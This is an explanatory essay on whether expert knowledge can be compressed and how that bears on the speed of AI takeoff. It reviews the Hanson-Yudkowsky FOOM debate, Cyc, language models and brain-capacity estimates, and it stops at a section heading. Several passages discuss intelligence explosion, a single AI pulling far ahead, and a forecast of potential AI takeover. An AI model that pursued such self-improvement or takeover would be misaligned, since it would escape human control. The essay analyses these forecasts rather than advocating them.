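# The compressibility of expert knowledge and the speed of AI takeoff

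## What does it mean to compress expertise, and why might takeoff depend on it?

The compressibility of expert knowledge is the degree to which a short description can capture everything a competent surgeon, chip designer or Go player has learned. Information theory has an exact measure of how short that description can be. Compressibility matters to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) because it bears on how suddenly AI might overtake people. If a few powerful ideas are enough to regenerate most domain knowledge (the facts, skills and judgement that make someone good at one field), one small AI system might quickly become good at nearly everything. That looks much harder if domain knowledge consists mostly of separate facts and skills.

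The sudden scenario is called an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. The phrase comes from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. In a passage that Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design still better ones.

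A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. It is fast if it lasts months or less, and local if one project pulls far ahead of all others. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, describes the typical local case as a single AI system and a small supporting team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finding one big innovation in software architecture. A report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy instead measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. This period starts before AI reaches human level across the board, so the same future can look gradual by this measure and abrupt by the other.

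A feedback loop can die out or grow slowly instead of exploding. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons each one leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's pile reached k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the pile as an illustration and disclaims any argument by analogy, but it helps show two ways missing knowledge could restrain a takeoff. If each improvement to an AI takes more new detail to find than the last, the return on improvement drops and the loop may die out. If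 the detail can be found only through long experiments, the loop can keep growing, but only as fast as the experiments allow.

Informed people disagree widely about which of these to expect. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). A day earlier the futurist Ramez Naam had published a sceptical essay, *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). By mid-November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was predicting very rapid progress and a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he concedes to sceptics that AI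 models lack basic learning capabilities, which makes them less productive.

### Two tables with a million entries each

A multiplication table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries. The largest, 1,000,000, takes 20 bits to write in binary (a bit is a single 0 or 1), so storing every entry at that width would take 20 million bits. A few lines of code can regenerate the table by printing i × j for every row i and column j, and those lines take up a few hundred bits. Changing 1,000 to 10,000 in both places adds two characters to the code and produces a table with a hundred times as many entries.

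A second table lists random seven-digit telephone numbers for a million subscribers, in a fixed order. Each number has ten million possible values, so it takes about 23.25 bits (log₂ 10,000,000), and the whole list takes about 23 million bits, a little under three megabytes. On paper the two tables are about the same size. But no rule generates the telephone numbers, so someone who has memorised 999,999 of them knows nothing about the last one.

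The description length of a body of knowledge is the number of bits in the shortest description anyone has found for it. Its theoretical minimum is the Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x, the knowledge written out as a string, and then halts. Knowledge is compressible when its description length is much smaller than the length of x.

Almost no telephone list of this kind can be shortened much by any program, however clever. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008) by counting programs, which are also strings of bits. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So the fraction of n-bit strings that any program can shorten by more than k bits is below 2⁻ᵏ. With k = 20, fewer than one in a million strings of 23 million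 bits can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

The choice of programming language hardly matters. A program in one general-purpose language becomes a program in another if you put a translator in front of it, so the two values of K differ by at most a constant that does not grow with x. However, K is uncomputable, which means that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity. A file compressor gives an upper limit, but in general nobody can tell whether a shorter description exists. The digits of π look as patternless as the telephone list, yet a short program can print them. We expect the telephone numbers not to compress because we know that chance produced them. We don't have that kind of evidence for surgery or chip design, so the claim that expertise in those fields does not compress mostly means that nobody has compressed it yet.

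### What expertise is made of

Most real knowledge lies between the two tables. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a table listing the heights from which someone dropped an object and the time each fall took. Newton's law predicts the times closely, so a good description states the law in a few coefficients, lists the heights, and adds the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. The total length is L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data once you have the hypothesis. A richer hypothesis makes the first term longer and the second shorter, and the best description minimises the sum. Grünwald treats all learning as a search for regularities that shorten the description.

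Some regularities shorten a description by only a fixed proportion. A long string of coin tosses with four times as many 0s as 1s can be compressed to about 72% of its length at best, so a string twice as long needs a description twice as long. If a field of expertise is like this, its general principles are real and useful, but the amount of detail still grows with the number of cases the expert has to handle.

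But an expert does not have to reproduce every detail. In the falling-object table, the deviations may be only measurement error, in which case a physicist who ignored them would predict new falls just as well. In the telephone list every digit counts, because one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. The relevant length for competence is therefore that of the shortest description that *performs* as well as the expert, which can be far shorter than a description of everything the expert remembers. Anyone who claims that expertise does not compress has to show that the detail a short description leaves out improves performance.

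Much of expertise is also tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state. It is common in sport, cooking and music. Scientists have it too, and many successful ones are poor at explaining what makes their practice succeed, according to the episode notes to Mindscape's *James Evans on Innovation, Consolidation, and the Science of Science* (2025). The discussion at *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* attributes such skill to learned distinctions. For example, a musician at first hears a blur of sound, but learns to hear separate phrases by practicing with quick, clear feedback on each piece.

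Tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, but it may still be compressible. The difficulty of explaining how to balance a bicycle does not rule out a short control program that captures the skill. Knowledge can also be easy to state but incompressible, like the telephone list. Tacitness does mean that a learner cannot get the knowledge just by asking, and has to watch, practise, or work it out again.

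### Stored size, acquisition cost and transfer

The stored size of knowledge is how much room it takes up. It differs from the computation, experiments and waiting time needed to obtain the knowledge, and either can be large when the other is small. The telephone list is incompressible, but anyone with access to the directory can copy it in a second. The combination of a six-digit safe takes only 20 bits to store, but a person without it may need up to a million tries to find it. Whether a new drug beats a placebo is a single bit, but finding out can take thousands of patients and several years.

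Go is the clearest example of the gap between simple rules and expertise. Its rules fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. A short program that searched every possible continuation would play perfectly, but it would need more computing time than anyone will ever have. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by that measure perfect Go is very simple. Human players spend years learning shortcuts that spare them this search. Anyone who argues that expertise is easy to acquire because the world has simple laws has to account for Go.

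Transfer is improvement in one field caused by learning in another. It has a counterpart in description length, since two fields that share structure can be described more briefly together than separately. But a learner can miss what two fields share, and some of what it learns will be specific to one field however the learner is designed. A commenter on the essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* points out that getting good at chess partly means learning about particular configurations of pieces, which doesn't help even at Go. The same commenter distinguishes improving a skill from improving the process that produces skills. For example, a better way of learning chess openings may help with many other things, while a better opening helps only with chess.

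A learner can be much smaller before it learns than afterwards. The code that trains a neural network can be a few thousand lines long, while the trained network may contain billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The extra information comes from the training data. The shortest description of a program's output can exceed the shortest description of the program and its inputs together by at most a constant. So a general learner, a system that can learn to be competent in many fields, may start out tiny, but any incompressible knowledge it ends up with has to come from outside.

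In this debate, "small" can therefore mean a short program before any learning, little storage after learning, or (as in Hanson's picture of a local explosion) few resources compared with the rest of the world. A system could easily be small in one sense and enormous in another.

### The two arguments

The sceptic's argument has its best-known source in Hanson (2014), in *Irreducible Detail*, who holds that most of the value in intelligence comes from accumulating many expensive parts. In numbered form it runs:

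1. Competence across many fields takes a very large stock of domain knowledge.
2. Most of that knowledge does not compress.
3. So a small agent can neither hold the knowledge nor quickly rebuild it.
4. So AI improves piece by piece through the work of many contributors, and takeoff is slow and widely shared.

The opposing argument, which owes most to Yudkowsky, puts the weight on architecture, the general design of a mind, where the sceptic puts it on content, everything a mind or a society has learned and stored:

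5. Competence comes mainly from a general ability to learn and reason, and that ability has a short description.
6. The domain knowledge that a task still requires either compresses or is quick to acquire.
7. So a small agent with a good enough design can soon become competent in many fields, AI research among them.
8. So its improvements to itself compound, and it pulls far ahead of everyone else within months or less.

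Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps.

| Question | Premises it tests |
|---|---|
| Do human brains show that a small learner is enough? | 5 |
| How much knowledge fits in a language model, and which abilities shrink? | 2, and "hold" in 3 |
| Can reasoning be separated from knowledge? | 1 and 5 |
| Must expertise stay divided among specialised modules? | 5 and 7, through transfer |
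| Can AI acquire missing expertise quickly? | 6, and "quickly rebuild" in 3 |
| Does AI research depend on a few insights or on many details? | 7 and 8 |
| How fast would takeoff be under each answer? | 4 and 8 |

Neither conclusion follows from the premises as stated. Premise 2 doesn't imply premise 3, because incompressible knowledge may still fit in a machine. Whether it fits depends on how many bits there are and how many the machine can store (for language models, researchers have measured the bits per parameter). Nor does it follow that rebuilding is slow, since much incompressible knowledge is in libraries and can be copied. The sceptic needs the further claim that much of what matters is unwritten and takes substantial time in the world to rediscover. Even then, premise 3 covers only small agents, not a company with several giant data centres.

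The step from premise 7 to premise 8 of the opposing argument is weak. An agent that learns quickly gets far ahead only if others cannot soon do the same, and that is harder to ensure when the key insight has a short description. If the secret of general competence fits in a few pages, a rival can steal those pages or come up with the same idea. A more compact insight therefore strengthens the case for a fast takeoff but, in this respect at least, weakens the case for a local one.

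The sceptic's view also allows for fast growth without concentration. Yudkowsky describes a middle scenario, which he roughly attributes to Hanson, in which no single AI ever contributes more than a tiny fraction of total progress, but the world economy still ends up doubling every month to every year.

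## How did Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky frame the dispute?

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from the career of the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In the 1970s Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, a program that started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for building new concepts and judging which were interesting. It reportedly rediscovered the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, then stopped finding anything worthwhile. Lenat concluded that the program had used up its heuristics, and it could not invent new ones.

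Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also create and change heuristics. Heuristics that led to good results gained higher scores and ran more often. In 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko in a tournament of the game Traveller, where players design a fleet of warships on a fixed budget and then fight. A typical opponent had about 20 huge ships, while Eurisko had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. Most opponents resigned within minutes. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982. But Lenat had gone through its results every morning, deleting bad heuristics and adding others, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%.

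Eurisko eventually stopped producing new results too, because the rules it used to create new rules stopped working after a dozen or so uses. Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they know enough about many subjects to always find a new analogy. For example, a doctor might think of encircling an infection as a general encircles an army. On this view, a program learns slowly because it knows little, so someone has to give it knowledge first, and a better search method won't help much.

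### Thirty million assertions

Lenat started doing that in 1984 with a project called Cyc. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) presented it as a remedy for large programs that took enormous labour to build and broke down on problems their builders had not foreseen. Cyc's staff wrote down common sense in a formal language, and a program called an inference engine used logic to derive conclusions from it. They entered, for example, that an apple falls if you let go of it and that an apple is not bigger than a person (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016). Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would begin to learn by reading and by running its own experiments.

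Lenat (1995), in the progress report *CYC*, counted about a million hand-written axioms after a person-century of work. He had very high hopes for machine learning over the next ten years, but the breakthrough never came. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the final size at roughly 30 million assertions, after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending.

These totals allow a crude test of Lenat's theory, though the person-years include programming and everything else the company did. Cyc gained about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 after that (29 million over 1,900 person-years). The rate rose by only about half, but it should have risen far more if knowing more made learning much faster.

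Cyc was expensive because each assertion cost nearly seven dollars to acquire. Storage was never the difficulty. An assertion linking three terms from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 50 bits, and even at ten times that length, 30 million assertions would fit in two gigabytes.

Lenat kept defending curated knowledge. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed joining language models to a reasoner like Cyc, so that people could audit every step of an argument and the source of every fact in it. They complained that language models understood too little about how the world works. In one example, ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but then could not tell whether he dies during the play. This is fair evidence about a 2023 system but weak evidence about current ones.

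### Content and architecture

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the in-person debate. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who at the time hoped to build a self-improving AI, predicted a fast, local takeoff. He called it "FOOM" and expected it to last weeks or hours. Hanson objected mainly to the claim that takeoff would be local.

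Hanson took Lenat's side in the post "I Heart Cyc". He argued that if architecture is overrated, a takeoff that depends on a brilliant architecture is less plausible. He admired the size, scope and integration of Cyc's knowledge base and expected serious AI projects to want to import it. He was less optimistic about Cyc itself, because it seemed to hold such a small fraction of common sense that human-level AI was probably a long way off.

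Hanson later counted a system's small, modular features as content and its most important, least modular ones as architecture. He liked to compare minds with cities. You could build a better New York in the desert, with the subways and pipes in the right places, but hardly anyone would come, because New York's value lies mostly in the many people already there doing specific things. He thought the same of minds, and in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) he wrote that superintelligences would get their broad abilities "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources".

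One weakness of the analogy is that a rival AI project may be able to copy much of another mind's content, or of the world's, while a rival city cannot copy New York's inhabitants. How much copying helps depends on how easily the project can use what it copies.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless because its symbols meant something only to the people who read them. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would play exactly as before. Cyc might still count, or check simple sets of axioms for consistency, but the rest of its apparent knowledge would vanish. He added that a chimpanzee, whose brain is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc, could be trained to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" and still not know what the capital of France is.

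Hanson replied that the test was unfair. He argued that if someone replaced every word you heard or spoke with a random string, you couldn't hold a conversation either, and that conversation is a kind of action. He thought nobody yet knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was a good first ability to build on.

Language models make Yudkowsky's objection look too broad. They receive text as arbitrary numbers that stand for words and parts of words. If developers shuffled those numbers consistently before training, the model would learn just as well, because it learns from the relations among the symbols across an enormous amount of text. So a system can apparently become very capable from symbols alone, without any senses. The objection still applies to Cyc, which probably recorded far too few of those relations and had no good way to find the rest.

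Yudkowsky argued that people overlook the algorithms that acquire and use knowledge because nobody can observe their own neural circuitry at work. Without those algorithms, he said, a store of facts is "only a tape recorder playing back human words". He thought a mind that has them can go beyond the knowledge it inherits. Humans had quickly developed content that let them outcompete species with a head start of millions of years, and he expected a machine with a better architecture to do the same to humans. Hanson attributed human success to language and culture, which let people accumulate one another's discoveries.

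Hanson imagined taking some humans, improving their mental architecture a little and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He was sure that the rest of us would still outcompete them, because we would have civilisation's accumulated content and they would not. Yudkowsky could accept that and still expect a takeoff, because his AI would not be cut off in this way. In 2011 he described it taking a lot of information off the internet, which it would understand by itself and absorb very rapidly. The two men therefore agreed that a powerful AI would end up with a great deal of content, but disagreed about how hard that content would be to get and whether one project could get it long before the others.

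Part of the quarrel was about words. When Yudkowsky asked whether a baby gets "raw data" fed into the right architecture, Hanson answered that a baby has a good architecture but also a lot of genetically encoded information about which patterns to expect and attend to. He counted all of that as content. Yudkowsky said this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that the AI would start with substantially less. In 2011 Hanson granted that a box the size of a human brain could be vastly more powerful than a brain, but said he would call most of the difference content where Yudkowsky might call it architecture. The substantive question is whether a few changes would produce most of the improvement. If a better mind instead differs from ours in a million small ways, it hardly matters which label we use for them.

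### Could AIs trade what they learn?

Suppose a hundred AI projects each find one improvement a month, each improvement raises performance by 1%, and the improvements can all be used together. A project that can use everyone's results improves by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, every month. One that works alone improves by 1%, and to keep up it would have to find improvements a hundred times as fast as its average rival. But if no project can use another's results, one that finds two improvements a month will steadily pull away from the rest. Takeoff is therefore much more likely to be local if learned content and improved methods are hard for projects to share.

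Yudkowsky thought learned concepts were hard to pass from one AI to another. In 2008 you could buy databases of chess games, but you could not buy a package of learned chess concepts and plug it into a new program. Research groups used wildly different architectures. He argued that even two copies of the same program would have trouble. If both saw an apple for the first time, and each formed its own concept of it and built further thoughts on that concept, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He expected the same barrier to stop projects from trading improvements to their code. He thought AIs clever enough to translate between designs would also be clever enough to do AI research themselves, and by then a takeoff might already have started.

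He allowed that programmers could deliberately build a family of similar AIs that shared content with each other, and that superintelligences would probably manage the translation eventually. He also warned that sharing among AIs would not save humans, who could not install the improvements in their own brains.

Hanson replied that variety is normal in a young technology. People once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes, then found out what worked and settled on standards. He expected commercial AI to standardize too, because customers want products that fit together and groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch. The AI sector as a whole might then grow very fast, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead.

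Hanson did accept one route to a local jump, which was to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer (whole-brain emulation). An emulation is useless if it is only almost right, so a team would go from having nothing useful to having everything the scanned person knew. If computing were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could very quickly make many copies. This fits his general view because one team would acquire a vast stock of content all at once.

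### Fifteen years later

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay on the online forum LessWrong, reviewed the debate and scored the predictions made in it. The reviewer asked whose view would have left someone who held it less surprised by later events.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
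| Can AIs easily exchange learned content? | No | Yes, as standards emerge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good architecture skip most human content? | Largely | No | Too unclear to call |

Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better, but allowed that someone who cared a lot about Cyc might call it a draw. Hanson had already softened his position somewhat by 2011, when he wrote that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

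The evidence on computing power counts most heavily against Yudkowsky. He had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and maybe one from 1996. But the amount of computation in large training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. According to one commenter's figures, that came to a more than 10,000-fold increase, while algorithms for the same kind of task became about 44 times more efficient. Another commenter replied that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a copy of the 2017 paper introducing the transformer, the network design behind most language models, than from a shipment of modern chips. That may be right, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's desktop estimate, because a researcher with the paper would still have had to buy or build a lot of hardware.

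The commenters disagreed most about whether AI systems can share what they have learned. The reviewer sided with Hanson because nearly everyone now uses neural networks, mostly transformers, and developers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another. In some cases, averaging the parameters of two networks even produces a sensible mixture of both. One commenter was astonished by this verdict and would have given the point to Yudkowsky, arguing that two language models can't learn from each other by exchanging their internal representations. Another agreed and added that developers mostly train new systems from scratch and throw the old ones away.

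A third commenter answered that averaging does work for language models if they had the same starting point and the same early training. The first objector thought this ruled out most pairs of models. But developers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, and hobbyists were already using text from OpenAI's GPT-4 to improve versions of Meta's smaller LLaMA models. Someone else suggested that people rarely try to combine language models because most models are trained on the same text, so each would gain little from the others.

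Hanson and Yudkowsky both have a point because they were answering different questions. Yudkowsky was roughly right about the mechanics. Two networks trained separately do end up with different internal codes, and he predicted that cheap computing would make it easier to share the data and repeat the learning. His premise held up fairly well, but it did not imply that knowledge would stay local. A rival may be able to get the same knowledge by training on the same text or on the first model's answers, even if the two models encode it differently.

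Methods spread too. Most groups adopted the transformer after its inventors published it, and a better version would help with speech, images and text. The next important method may not spread, however, because a company can keep its results secret. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that his own institute planned to do this and hoped everyone else would publish.

Cyc was a poor test of Hanson's hope for a common stock of knowledge. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that outsiders may have ignored Cyc because it was a closed system.

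### Which side do language models favour?

Years after the debate, Yudkowsky said that reality had proved even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He had argued that complex architectures should generalise across many fields, but GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, generalised even more with a simpler architecture. This unpleasantly surprised him and changed his forecast. If developers can reach interesting levels of ability just by adding computing power, AI can become very capable before any self-improvement begins, and the world might spend a while with systems that are impressive but not superintelligent.

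The reviewer was not convinced that Yudkowsky deserved the credit. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without a special brain region for it, but the reviewer searched the whole debate and did not find that argument. Yudkowsky did claim that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but he did not clearly predict that a *simple* design would be enough. He was also scornful of neural networks, partly because their builders could not explain how they worked, and language models are neural networks that their builders only partly understand.

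Hanson also did badly on this point. He had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and had expected AIs that could use Cyc long before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. Instead, developers trained a fairly simple network on a large share of everything people have written and got systems that outperform Cyc at practically everything.

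But language models needed a great deal of human writing. The reviewer noted that the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists 18 people who worked on the data, more than it lists for the architecture. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without studying any human games. In 2023, one commenter called such game-playing systems the exception, arguing that the systems closest to being useful relied very heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. The claim about new knowledge is out of date, since AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics, but those systems still started from human text.

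Language models therefore support Hanson's view of what a capable mind contains and Yudkowsky's view of how it can acquire that content. A short program can absorb a civilisation's written knowledge without anyone sorting it into axioms first, which removes most of the labour that made Cyc fail. But the program needs enormous computing power, which makes success by a small team in a basement less likely. The support for Hanson is also limited. Developers used a vast stock of human content because it was available and easy to copy, and their success doesn't show whether an AI could have worked out the same things for itself, or how much of that text it has to keep to perform well.

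## Do human brains show that a small learner is enough?

People learn from far less text than language models do, so the human brain may be a better test of how little a general learner needs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack and that nobody has yet worked out how to program. He offers the brain as proof that such a core exists. Not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans used one brain design to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

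From this, Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, concludes that nobody will have to do a lot of research to fit AI to a new job such as industrial design. Most people expect that someone, whether a person or an AI, will have to. He argues that the world's 8 billion human brains share basically one design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can just learn it. Similarly, a person who has never piloted a certain remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within a few hours, without any change to the brain's design.

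*General intelligence* contains an earlier version of the argument. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA and have brains about a third the size of ours, but they can learn far fewer kinds of things. So whatever lets humans learn more looks like a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee.

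### How much fits in a genome?

The description of the inherited design can be no longer than the genome. DNA uses four letters, so each letter carries at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, so it holds at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The brain's share is presumably much smaller, because the genome also describes the rest of the body and contains a lot of repetition.

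In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares this limit with the information needed to list every connection in a brain. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, so specifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. With 1,000 connections per neuron, there are 10¹⁴ connections, and a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A tiny worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections can inherit a complete list, but the human genome has to hold rules for growing a brain instead. Zador calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck".

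The limit supports part of premise 5 of the argument for a fast takeoff, which holds that the general ability to learn has a short description. But 775 megabytes is not short by the standards of software. A program to train a neural network can be written in 5,000 lines of 40 characters each, or 200 kilobytes. The genome has room for nearly 4,000 such programs, so it could hold a lot of specific know-how as well as a method of learning.

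Zador thinks that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that innate structure is also what lets animals learn so quickly. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch and colts can walk within hours, which leaves almost no time for learning. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and the young of one species still dig their own species' kind of burrow when foster mothers of the other species raise them. Zador's view supports Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky that a baby starts life with a lot of content.

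If 5% of our DNA differs from that of chimpanzees, the differing letters come to about 39 megabytes, and many of them presumably have nothing to do with the brain. But this small difference builds on everything we share with chimpanzees. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and thought it worked only because of a billion years of evolved skill at seeing and moving. On that view, anyone who builds an AI from scratch also has to supply a foundation like those older skills.

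The success of language models weakens this argument. Zador wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old at language or reasoning, and could not load a dishwasher. Networks have since become very good at language and reasoning without first learning to move around like an animal. But they needed far more words than any child hears, so perhaps training data can replace some of what evolution put in our genes.

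### Growing a network from a small genome

Zador and three colleagues later tested whether a very short genome can carry a specific skill, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They trained a neural network with about 636,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits and gave each of its artificial neurons a binary label. Then they trained a much smaller network to predict the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. The small network served as a genome, because it could regrow the large one connection by connection. The researchers trained the large network a little, fitted the small one to it, regrew the large one, and repeated this 500 times.

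A genome with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the original network, produced a network that recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own. Full training reached about 98%, and random guessing would get 10%. With 1,038-fold compression, the new network still recognised 79% before training. On colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training.

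So a short genome can hold a useful skill, at least in simple tasks like these. Trained networks usually have more parameters than they need, though, and standard methods can delete 90% of them with little loss, so a high compression factor partly reflects an oversized original. Even the best results in the experiment, about 3,500-fold compression on a video game, are far below the 600,000-fold gap that Zador calculated for the human brain.

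The results on learning fit Byrnes's argument less well. His argument requires a genome that encodes a powerful way to learn, but the regrown networks only started from a better position and then improved at the same rate as networks that began from random settings. A genome trained on digits even slowed learning slightly when Shuvaev and colleagues moved on to pictures of clothing. The compressed genome was more useful when they went from the colour photographs to house numbers, where it helped as much as copying the entire trained network. The benefit came from the early layers, which pick out basic features of images. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

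The experiment shows that a narrow bottleneck isn't enough to produce a better learner. It doesn't show that evolution couldn't find a general way to learn. The experiment selected for good performance at birth and kept the learning rule fixed, so the genome couldn't improve that rule.

### Is the cortex one learning machine?

Byrnes believes the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random, repeated across about 100 million small units with roughly six layers each. If so, the core of intelligence could be described in far less than 775 megabytes, because one unit and a rule for copying it would cover most of the design.

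Some evidence suggests that a small learner is enough. Zador writes that the areas of cortex that handle sight and hearing have much the same wiring. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* mentions that in people blind since birth, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille or hearing words. The visual cortex is therefore probably not built only for seeing.

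Other evidence suggests that evolution prepared some areas for particular jobs. Adults with damage to one small area can lose the ability to tell faces apart but not other objects, and a very rare disorder does the reverse. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. Zador also notes that each area of cortex has its own peculiarities.

These findings fit together fairly well if the cortex is mostly uniform but has some innate hints. A rough preference for faces would lead a baby to look at a lot of them, and the baby could learn the rest from what it sees. Zador thinks the circuitry for faces is innate but each of us has to learn the particular faces we know. Even several thousand such hints could have a short description.

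But nobody can write the description down. Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories of the cortical layers contradict one another, and that simulations built on them are too simple to have any practical use. A circuit that repeats 100 million times can still be very complicated. Until someone works out how the circuit operates, the only firm limit on the length of the design is the loose one set by the genome.

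### How much does a trained expert hold?

A learner with a short design might still have to store an enormous amount to become an expert. Researchers have tried to measure how much people store, and chess was one of the first skills they studied. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Strong players did far better than weak ones on positions from real games, but lost most of their advantage when the pieces were placed at random. So they did not simply have better memories. Chase and Simon explained the result with "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as one item, and found that chunk size differs with expertise, according to *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019).

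Estimates usually put the number of chunks a master knows in the tens of thousands. Chess has 12 kinds of piece (counting colours) and 64 squares, so recording one piece and its place takes about 10 bits, and a chunk of five pieces takes about 50. Allowing 100 bits per chunk leaves plenty of room for a suggested move, and 100,000 such chunks would take 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. This figure is rough because the count depends on where the experimenter decides that one chunk ends and another begins. Playing well also takes calculation and judgement, not just the ability to rebuild a position.

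In 1986, Thomas Landauer made a much broader estimate, of how much people remember altogether. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes one of his methods, which converts scores on a picture-recognition test into bits by assuming that the mind stores a random code for each picture. Suppose you study 1,000 pictures and then wrongly claim to recognise 10% of new ones. If each code has b bits, a new picture will match one of the 1,000 stored codes by accident with a probability of about 1,000/2ᵇ. Setting this to 0.1 gives b ≈ 13, within the 10 to 14 bits per picture that Landauer found. His methods all gave totals of around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

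Landauer's estimate of how much a person learns in a lifetime is a sixth of the genome's capacity. If he is right, we can't assume that the inherited part of a mind is small and the learned part is large.

But the method counts only the bits someone needs to tell one item from another in a test. You may know much more about a picture than that, and a recognition test doesn't measure skills at all. Landauer replied to a critic in a paper whose title describes his figure as an estimate of how much people remember, "not of underlying cognitive capacities". Estimates based on the brain's hardware are far higher, because it has somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* defends Landauer's approach by arguing that the brain is highly redundant, so not every synapse need add to what it can remember. That seems reasonable, but the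 amount the tissue might hold is still at least 10,000 times what tests detect.

### Language is mostly vocabulary

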